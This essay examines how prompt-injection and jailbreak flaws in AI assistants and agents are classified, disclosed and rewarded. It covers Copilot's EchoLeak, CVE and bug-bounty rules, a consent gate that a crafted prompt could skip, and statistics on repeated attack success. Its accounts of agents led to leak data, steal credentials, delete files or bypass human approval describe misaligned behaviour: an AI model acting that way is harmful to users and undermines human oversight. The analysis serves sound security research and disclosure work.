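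Microsoft says this approach doesn't depend on blocking every injection. It compares the last stage to exploit mitigations, such as randomising where a program keeps things in memory, which leave programming errors in place but make them harder to use in an attack. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to get data out of an assistant, Microsoft blocked that route and later blocked similar ones. This fix works even if the model still follows the injected instructions.

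Prompt Shields is still arguably a security feature, because Microsoft offers it to customers as a defence against attacks and sends its alerts to Defender, the company's security monitoring product. Customers could reasonably expect protection from it. But Microsoft has told them that it will miss some attacks, so a single miss is consistent with what they were promised.

By contrast, a fault that stops the filter from running should count as a vulnerability even before anybody loses data. For example, a programming error might make the filter skip every attachment above a certain size. This would break the explicit rule that each attachment must be checked, and engineers could fix the error completely. A wording that always gets past the filter is harder to classify. It breaks no explicit promise, but it leaves customers with no protection against anyone who knows the wording. Under the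 current rules, there is no reason to report it until the attacker can also cause harm.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, Microsoft gave its highest severity to a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's data without the recipient clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system. According to Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, the attack began by getting past Copilot's injection classifier and put Outlook emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files and Teams chats at risk.

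Aim contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Aim told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried a fix in April but found further security problems in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month. Aim waited until the flaw was fully fixed and published its findings on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

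The flaw's CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, has two CVSS scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or Critical, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, rated it 7.5, or High. Both considered the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality high. Microsoft also judged that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could tamper with some data, but the database's analysts disagreed on both points. The record has only a dash for the affected version because Microsoft hosts the service and customers never install a numbered release.

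EchoLeak fits the top row of Microsoft's AI table because it exposes another user's data without requiring a click. If the EchoLeak email had got past the classifier but produced only a nonsensical summary, Microsoft would probably not have considered it a serious vulnerability. Neither CVSS score includes the classifier's failure rate. An email that worked once in 20 attempts would still be a severe threat to a company with thousands of employees.

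Microsoft has continued to patch Copilot flaws that expose data. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the organisation's incident monitor, describes how prompt injection combined with web security flaws exposed emails and authentication codes. The security company Varonis discovered the vulnerability, and Microsoft patched it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Varonis also found a leak affecting both the personal and business versions of Copilot, and that Microsoft fixed it in August.

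### The dispute over Copilot in January 2026

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, publicly claimed in January 2026 to have found four vulnerabilities in Copilot. His findings included ways to extract the system prompt, get around a restriction on file uploads and run commands inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Microsoft closed his reports, saying they didn't qualify as security vulnerabilities. TecnetOne, a security company, presented the disagreement as a question of where AI security ends and the structural limitations of AI begin.

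Microsoft's ordinary bug bar gives some support to Russell's position, because the product had restrictions and he got past them. He also tried the same methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused them all. Those refusals make it harder to dismiss the product's behaviour as something every language model does, but the comparison is suggestive at best, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later attempt.

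Microsoft's decision follows from its published rules, which explicitly exclude leaked system prompts and include no test of whether a competitor's product would have prevented the failure. Commands that stay inside a sandbox affect nobody else as long as the isolation works, and running code there may be what the sandbox is for. The rules would have treated an escape from the sandbox, or access to another customer's files, differently.

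The upload restriction is the hardest part of Microsoft's case to defend. A limit on which files a user may upload is a stated rule that a program can enforce without judging meaning. Microsoft therefore can't excuse the failure by arguing that language models are inherently unpredictable. It could still argue that the restriction wasn't meant as a security feature, or that an unapproved file in a user's own session threatens no one. Whether that is convincing depends on what the restriction was meant to prevent.

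Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw the same month. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack, again discovered by Varonis, in which one click on a link let an outsider take over a user's Copilot session and extract data. Like some of Russell's findings, Reprompt relied on the assistant following instructions it should have ignored. Unlike them, it gave an attacker someone else's data, so Microsoft's two decisions are consistent.

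The rule creates a problem for researchers who find only part of an attack. A way past the injection filter might be harmless until somebody combines it with a way to extract data, and the combination is then rated Critical. Microsoft reviews submissions case by case and may credit a researcher whose report leads to a fix, even if it pays nothing. But a researcher who has found only the filter bypass has little assurance that MSRC will treat it as a vulnerability, and so has a good reason to keep it private while looking for a way to extract data.

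## Which language-model flaws receive a CVE identifier

EchoLeak has a CVE identifier, even though Copilot is a hosted service. A prompt that got past Copilot's injection filter but leaked nothing would probably not have received one. Defenders use these identifiers to match advisories, scanner results and patches from different vendors, as Keller points out in *No CVE, no problem*, so they can easily miss a flaw that doesn't have one.

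### How organisations assign identifiers

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers and publish their records. There were more than 530 in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are vendors that cover their own products, while others are open-source projects, national response teams, bug bounty companies or researchers. Each may assign identifiers only within its approved scope.

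Under the CVE Program's current rules, an assignment goes roughly as follows.

1. The finder contacts the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, which gets the first opportunity to assign.
2. The CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. It needs "reasonable evidence" and a security impact, such as an increase in the attacker's access.
3. The CNA decides how many vulnerabilities there are, mainly by asking whether engineers could fix each one separately.
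4. If the flaw is public or soon will be, the CNA assigns a number and publishes a record, at most 72 hours after it discloses the flaw. The record must include an affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a description and a public reference.

A vendor can refuse to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, known as a Root, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root directs another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw isn't public and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute procedure. The August 2026 revision made it easier to get an identifier when the vendor agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign one. The finder can now ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

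### Where the rules fit badly

A CVE record can identify an affected product by dates if it has no version number, and the CVE rules provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But when a developer changes a model without announcing it, those dates depend on what the developer chooses to reveal.

A flaw does not need a code change, or any fix at all, to receive an identifier. The difficulty is deciding how many identifiers to assign. Suppose a developer retrains a model against one jailbreak, and the success rates of five related jailbreaks also fall, by different amounts. It is unclear whether engineers could have fixed the six separately. The rules recommend a single identifier when a CNA is unsure, which at least prevents a new identifier for every reworded jailbreak. They also let a CNA treat what remains after an incomplete fix as either the old vulnerability or a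 new one. If retraining cut a classifier's miss rate from 10% to 1%, a CNA could therefore keep the old record or add a new one, and it would have the same choice after each further retraining that left some misses.

The term "reasonable evidence" does not specify a number of trials or a minimum success rate for reproducing a flaw. One CNA could accept transcripts showing 3 successes in 20 attempts, and another could reject them.

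The rule on detection is the biggest obstacle to a language-model flaw receiving a CVE identifier. Version 4.1 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* (May 2025) recommended against counting a detection bypass as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The 2026 version of the rule applies to "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques", with exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in its implementation.

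Under the old wording, a company that advertised a classifier as catching a particular attack risked a CVE if the classifier missed it. The new wording doesn't mention such claims, but its exceptions are only examples, so these claims might still count. A programming error that made a filter skip large attachments would clearly qualify as an implementation flaw. A prompt that gets past the filter every time probably wouldn't qualify unless it showed that the whole technique was ineffective, and the rules set no miss rate for deciding that.

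It is also unclear whether refusal training is a detection technique, because it changes the model's own responses. The exclusion may therefore not cover a jailbreak of a model that has no classifier. If a CNA still can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend that it assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Read literally, this favours assigning identifiers to at least some jailbreaks.

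### The programme's guidance on AI

The CVE Program (2024) summarised its new technology-neutral approach as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" in its notes from an October 2024 workshop. The current rules still forbid CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology. A CNA therefore can't reject a flaw merely because it involves AI, but the rule doesn't help determine which AI failures are vulnerabilities.

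A working group was preparing a document on when AI flaws should receive CVE identifiers, according to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for 8 January. By the 1 October meeting (CVE Board, 2025), the group had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and bugs that let a malicious model file run code when a program loads it. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The CVE programme doesn't appear to have published the playbook since.

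Most of the CVE Program's 2026 material on AI concerns flaws that AI systems find in other software. Notes from a July forum on that subject, for which more than 700 people registered, describe a surge of reports, many of them duplicates or false positives, but set no rule for flaws in models (CVE Program, 2026). The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover in some other suppliers' products. Participants must provide "reproducible evidence", have a human validate it and give the most usable information they can about affected versions. Someone reporting a jailbreak in one of those companies' own hosted models would struggle to meet the same standard.

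### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. The assignment policy OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November covers technical security vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. The vulnerabilities must also have been found outside its standard internal security processes.

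OpenAI's CVE policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities which include behavior or content", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and encourages people to report safety issues through dedicated channels. OpenAI therefore calls these failures "vulnerabilities" but doesn't give them CVE identifiers. The CVE definition includes violations of a security policy, so whether a safety failure qualifies depends largely on whether a rule such as a ban on helping someone make a weapon is a security policy or only a rule about content. OpenAI's policy treats such a ban as a rule about content.

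A separate restriction excludes some ordinary security flaws. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for software it distributes but not for server-side issues, so a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT might not get one. This approach makes sense if the purpose of an identifier is to tell customers what to install. But the CVE rules also recommend disclosure and an identifier for a flaw that could cause significant harm, even if customers don't need to do anything. Under the rules, a technology type such as "cloud" cannot be the sole reason for a decision about assigning an identifier. OpenAI could still comply, because its policy excludes server-side issues only "generally".

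OpenAI's refusal doesn't have to be final. Under the CVE rules, a CNA can refuse in advance by documenting that it won't assign an identifier, and OpenAI's policy appears to do that for jailbreaks. A researcher could therefore ask a Root to decide on a jailbreak that is already public. The Root would still have to find that the jailbreak is a vulnerability, and it would have a good reason not to under the rule on imperfect detection.

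### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* excludes many of the same failures as OpenAI's policy, but based on where the fault lies rather than the type of harm. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. It argues that most CVEs proposed for models really concern bugs in that software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical properties that all such models share.

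NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a flaw should receive a CVE identifier by asking whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It answers no to both in almost all cases. When a jailbreak succeeds, the model has used its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

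It makes a comparison with SQL injection, where an attacker gets database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. The database runs the commands as designed, so the vulnerability is in the application that passed them on.

NVIDIA allows one exception. A model may deserve a CVE identifier if someone deliberately poisoned its training data and thereby created a reproducible backdoor specific to that weight file.

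If behaving as trained meant that a model had no vulnerability, a program with a memory error would have none either, because it executes its instructions exactly as written. Engineers call the program vulnerable because those instructions don't do what the developers intended. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model that complies with one has not done what they intended, even if every calculation was correct. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition also covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. It omits violation of a security policy, the clause a jailbreak is most likely to satisfy.

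The comparison with SQL injection is also weak because an application developer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, so no equally reliable separation is available. The application's developer can restrict what the model has access to, which is often the best defence against prompt injection. This restriction does little against a jailbreak that only produces harmful text, and only the model's developer can improve the refusal training.

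NVIDIA's second question is more persuasive. An identifier for "this model is susceptible to jailbreaks" would be useless, because every model is. But some failures are more specific. John Russell's methods worked on Copilot while Claude refused them, which might matter to a customer choosing between the two. NVIDIA's own exception suggests that a flaw should qualify if it is specific and reproducible, and some jailbreaks may be both.

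### A common name for failures in hosted models

The best reply to both companies is that users of a hosted model also need a common name for a known failure. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that the CVE programme exists to solve a naming problem. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security company, added that a record identifies a vulnerability but does not set its priority for an organisation. If they are right, neither the lack of a patch nor doubt about a flaw's severity is a reason to withhold a CVE identifier.

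Suppose a bank runs its customer assistant on a hosted model, and a jailbreak for that model starts to circulate. The bank can't patch the model, but it can add a filter, switch off a feature or move to a different model. Before choosing, it needs to know whether the jailbreak its testers found is the one the developer claims to have fixed. If three researchers have published it under different names, the bank can't easily tell whether it has one problem or three. The CVE rules recommend an identifier when a vulnerability requires action or a risk assessment by anyone other than the vendor, and the bank has to act and assess its risk. Keller, who has a commercial interest in the subject as a product manager at the security company Zafran, blames the lack of a shared standard for inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs.

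An identifier is useful only if people agree on what it covers. A jailbreak record would need to give the model, the dates, the number of attempts and the success rate, but a CVE record has no required field for the last two.

Publishing the details of a flaw can also do harm. A CVE record needs at least one public reference with information about the specific flaw. Customers can usually protect themselves against a flaw in ordinary software by installing a patch, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so public details could help attackers for as long as it works. This is a reason to limit the details, not to withhold an identifier, and the identifier wouldn't have to come from the CVE programme.

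### Two jailbreaks with a public advisory

In April 2025, CERT/CC assigned two jailbreaks one of its own public identifiers, VU#667211. Its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight services affected by the first: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak and Jacob Liddle the second.

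CERT/CC claimed that almost the same wording worked on the different services, and took this as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems. It described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but warned that attackers could use them to get help with weapons, controlled substances, phishing emails and malware. It considered the risk greater because so many services shared the weakness. The note doesn't include model versions, the number of attempts or success rates, so readers can't tell whether the jailbreaks worked nearly every time or only occasionally, or whether some services resisted them better than others.

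The vendors' responses are also hard to interpret. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but its note includes a statement only from DeepSeek. CERT/CC reported receiving none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X, and the note has no entry for Microsoft. CERT/CC had notified most of these companies on 6 March, 50 days before publication, but X had only 17 days' notice.

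DeepSeek replied that no real information had leaked, because the model had hallucinated the internal parameters and system prompt shown in the example. It called the case "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although its description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The company apparently accepted that the jailbreak had happened but disagreed that it counted as a vulnerability.

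The note lists no CVE identifier, and none appears to have followed. Deciding how many to assign would have been hard. Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code get one identifier, and others should get separate ones. The vendors train their models separately, which suggests at least one identifier per service. If engineers could fix the two jailbreaks independently, there would be 15 identifiers, eight for the first jailbreak and seven for the second. But customers would probably find two more useful, one for each jailbreak.

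### A consent gate that a prompt could skip

On 25 August 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-78379 for a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for AI agents. One tool lets an agent run Python code on its host computer, and a consent gate is supposed to ask a human first. A crafted prompt could get the agent to call the tool in a way that skipped the gate, so a remote attacker might be able to run any Python code on the host. The record appears under CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which covers prompt injection.

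The gate is a deterministic control, since it should require approval before the code runs, however the model assesses the request. Reaching the gate is probabilistic, because the model may not always follow the crafted prompt. As with a race condition, each successful attack breaks a clear rule, even if attacks rarely succeed. Amazon could fix the gate without making any model better at recognising malicious prompts, and it told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

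Amazon scored the flaw 9.2 (Critical) under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 (High) under CVSS 3.1. It rated the attack as complex under 3.1 and as dependent on conditions at the target under 4.0. Neither score factors in how often a model would follow the prompt.

| | VU#667211 | CVE-2026-78379 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Eight hosted AI services | One downloadable package |
| Affected versions | None given | All before 0.8.5 |
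| What failed | Learned safeguards against harmful answers | A check for human consent |
| Remedy | Unspecified changes to the services | Upgrade to 0.8.5 |
| Severity | Low on their own, according to CERT/CC | 9.2 or 8.1 out of 10 |
| CVE identifier | None listed | Yes |

In both cases, a prompt got a model to do something it shouldn't have. In the Amazon case, the model's output then reached ordinary software that should have stopped it, and that software had a version number, a clear rule and a fix. The jailbreaks ended with text on the user's screen. Failures like Amazon's fit easily into the CVE system, even though the Amazon flaw affected one package and the jailbreaks affected eight of the best-known AI services.

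Two other records also list affected versions and cover flaws that could harm someone other than the attacker. GitLab, which makes software for developers, assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw that could let one user insert instructions for an AI agent and cause commands to run in other users' names. The other record concerns Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents. An attacker could plant instructions in Context7 that made a connected agent steal credentials and delete files.

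### The weakness class CWE-1427

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness rather than individual vulnerabilities. Its class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". The entry's status is still "Incomplete". The number of CVE records citing it was 19 in an October 2026 copy of the entry and 29 in a later copy.

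The definition places the fault in how the product constructs its prompts, which is close to NVIDIA's position. According to CWE, the possible consequences include leaked data, altered data, unauthorised commands and stolen privileges, and their extent depends largely on what the application uses the model for. Testers look for the weakness by trying known attacks and interpreting the results themselves.

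A jailbreak fits CWE-1427 only if it overrides a developer's instructions in the prompt. If a user types a harmful request and the model's refusal training fails, the prompt may contain no developer instructions for the model to confuse with the user's text. CWE-1427 is also an imperfect label for the Amazon flaw because it describes the route of attack, which was the prompt, rather than the gate that Amazon needed to repair. People who use these labels to count AI flaws may therefore be counting routes of attack instead of the underlying faults.

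### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI, meaning attacks on the AI itself. The system used an actor-critic design, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. It then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

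Roughly 2,000 of the records, or about 1.57%, were relevant to AI. About 1,340 (1.05% of all records) were supply chain vulnerabilities, and about 670 (0.52%) involved adversarial AI. The supply chain records, two-thirds of the AI-related total, described familiar kinds of software flaw in products used to build or run AI. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy remained underrepresented.

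Because these categories are so small, even a very accurate classifier can distort their totals. Wrongly labelling 0.5% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial AI would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category contained. The finding that AI-related records are a small minority is much more reliable than the exact split between the two AI categories.

The study also can't show how common attacks on AI are, because it counts only flaws that a CNA agreed to give a CVE identifier. It leaves out the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note and would also leave out a jailbreak that OpenAI handled through its safety channels. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed CVE descriptions and using sources beyond the public CVE list.

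## OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least half the time

The CVE rules require "reasonable evidence" of a flaw but don't specify how often it must recur. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, requires a third-party prompt injection to be reproducible "at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). An injection that hijacks an agent one time in twenty doesn't qualify, however much damage it does.

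### What the programme covers

The programme is for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty handles conventional vulnerabilities. Staff from both programmes sort the new reports and can move them from one programme to the other. OpenAI lists these areas:

- Agents. OpenAI wants reports of attacker text that reliably takes over a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it leak the user's sensitive information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or that do other harmful things, if the harm is plausible and material.
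- Proprietary information. This includes model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning.
- Account and platform integrity. Examples are getting around controls on automated use and evading a suspension or ban.

Jailbreaks are out of scope for this program, though OpenAI pays for some of them elsewhere. One example is a biology bounty that has since become permanent, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Under this program, OpenAI won't pay, for example, for a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or one that returns information anybody could find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside the listed areas if that flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

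The 50% condition applies only to third-party injections. The standard for the top reward of $7,500 is vaguer. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the issue must be "consistently reproducible" and of high severity, and the report must include clear steps to mitigate it. OpenAI keeps discretion over every reward. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, it had paid for two reports within a few days of the launch, at an average of $500.

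OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed the rule since. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes how OpenAI sharply raised payouts in its Security Bug Bounty in November 2026. OpenAI also began paying a bonus for a reliable proof of concept, which Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* puts at 15%. A bonus encourages researchers to make an attack reliable but still allows payment for one that isn't, while the 50% rule excludes any attack that works less than half the time.

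### What OpenAI leaves open

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, so one success in two attempts would satisfy its literal wording. It also doesn't specify whether the researcher's count or OpenAI's own determines if an attack qualifies, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 30%. It will succeed at least five times in a batch of ten about 15% of the time. A researcher who runs five such batches has a 56% chance that at least one meets the 50% threshold, and could honestly submit a recording of that batch. OpenAI's engineers would then probably fail to confirm the result.

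OpenAI also doesn't say whether the attack must work on more than one account, although each account gives the agent a different context. If an injection works every time on half of all accounts and never on the rest, its success rate across accounts is 50%, but anyone who tests on a single account will measure either 100% or 0%.

The model version matters at least as much. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an attack technique that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. If a researcher had reported it just before a model change, the attack could have easily met the rule in the researcher's tests but fallen far short in OpenAI's. OpenAI could reasonably decline to pay for an attack on a retired model, but it hasn't stated which version counts.

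Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a successful attack. An agent might start to follow the attacker's instructions and then stop to ask the user for approval. That attempt probably doesn't count, because OpenAI's wording requires a harmful action or a leak.

### How much a few trials can show

Even with all of this settled, a success rate measured in a few trials is only a rough estimate. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For five successes in ten trials, the exact version of the interval works like this. The lower end is the rate at which five or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 19%. The upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 81%. Each of the results below is a measured rate of exactly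 50%:

| Result | 95% exact interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 2 trials | 1% to 99% |
| 5 in 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 in 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 in 100 | 40% to 60% |

Going from ten trials to a hundred shrinks the interval to about a third of its width. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials.

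OpenAI's "at least 50%" rule could mean that an attack's measured success rate must reach 50%, or that the evidence must show that its true rate does. On the first reading, five successes in ten trials are enough, although an attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would still fall short 38% of the time by chance. The second reading is much stricter, because a researcher would need at least 9 successes in 10 trials, or 59 in 100, to rule out a true rate below 50% with 95% confidence. OpenAI presumably intends something closer to the first reading.

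Rare failures cause a different problem, because a tester may not see them at all. If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a tester who tries it ten times will more often than not conclude that it doesn't work. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 59 trials for this attack and 299 for one that works 1% of the time.

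The same arithmetic limits what a vendor can claim after failing to reproduce a report. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail twenty times in a row about 5% of the time, so a vendor that sees twenty failures in twenty trials can't rule out rates up to 14% with a one-sided 95% test. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, giving 15% here.

All of these figures concern one attack, repeated without changes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. By the approximation above, the success rate of attacks like those was probably below 0.05%. Willison agreed that developers' training against injection seemed to be making such attacks much harder, but pointed out that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail. More trials of the same kind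 can't provide that guarantee, because the interval only covers the kind of attack the tester tried.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The k-attempt success rate is therefore

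1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 5%, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 49% in thirteen and 51% in fourteen. Fourteen attempts at that rate are therefore slightly more likely to produce a success than one attempt with an attack that just meets OpenAI's 50% threshold.

The formula depends heavily on attempts being independent, and real targets differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose that half of all targets have p = 10% and the rest have p = 0, perhaps because their agents never read the part of the page where the attacker hid the text. The average is still 5%, but after fourteen attempts on one randomly chosen target, the attacker's chance of success is 39%, compared with 51% under the formula. After fifty attempts, the formula gives 92%, but the actual chance is just under 50%, which it can never exceed because half of the targets are immune.

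If each target has its own fixed success rate, this error is always an overestimate. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so the extra successes on weak targets don't make up for the missing ones on strong targets. Putting the average rate into the formula is therefore accurate only when every target has the same rate.

Only measurement can determine how much repeating an attack helps. A repeated attempt may be almost the same as the first, for example when an agent runs at temperature 0 and reads the same page in the same context. But attackers can also learn from a failure and change the text, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

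### Measured effects of repetition

Anthropic has published most of the public figures on how attack success rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared how four large developers reported prompt-injection tests in spring 2026, and only Anthropic showed this increase. OpenAI gave a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963 out of 1, based on attacks it already knew.

The table compares measured success rates with the rates the formula predicts from the success rate per attempt. For older models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical desktop. The newer results come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. All the Claude figures are for models without additional safeguards.

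| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
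| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker in every row, but always less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the gap is small at ten attempts and very large at a hundred.

The desktop test of Opus 5 shows why. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is about 15. All 15 were in the same scenario. The success rate was roughly 7.5% per attempt there and zero in the other thirteen, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios. With only 14 scenarios, the share that had a success is measured imprecisely, but even the upper end of the exact interval for 1 in 14 is 34%, far below the predicted 66%.

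The browser test of Opus 4.8 has the same pattern on a larger scale. Professional red-teamers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 81. In those 81 scenarios, about half of the attempts succeeded. The average success rate across all 129 scenarios was 31.5%, well below OpenAI's 50% threshold, but many individual attacks could still have met it.

A low average success rate doesn't show that every attack would fail a 50% rule. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's own indirect injection tests had an average success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If one attack in twenty worked 75% of the time and the others never did, the average would be 3.75%.

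The GPT-5.6 Sol row comes from a competitor's document and needs some caution. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. In that competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least some of the time. For the benchmark, Anthropic and its partners used 28 new scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, so the fifteen attempts presumably use different attacks rather than repeating one. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

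On that benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with fifteen. Anthropic points out that a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than fifteen attempts on Opus 5.

Safeguards can also affect per-attempt and per-scenario success rates differently. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes that check incoming material for injections reduced the share of successful attempts on Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. That is most likely due to chance, but a developer who published only one of these figures could still give quite a different impression of the safeguard than one who published the other.

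In Anthropic's browser test, none of the 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards on. Attempts in the same scenario tend to share a result, so they aren't independent. Counting each scenario once gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of about 2.3% of similar scenarios, compared with about 0.2% of attempts if they were all independent. This is still a strong result, but Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what people do in a browser.

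### Refusals that change with the random seed

The experiments above vary the attack or the scenario. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept each request fixed and varied only the sampling. He gave 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, so changing it can change the response. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

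Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 responses. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

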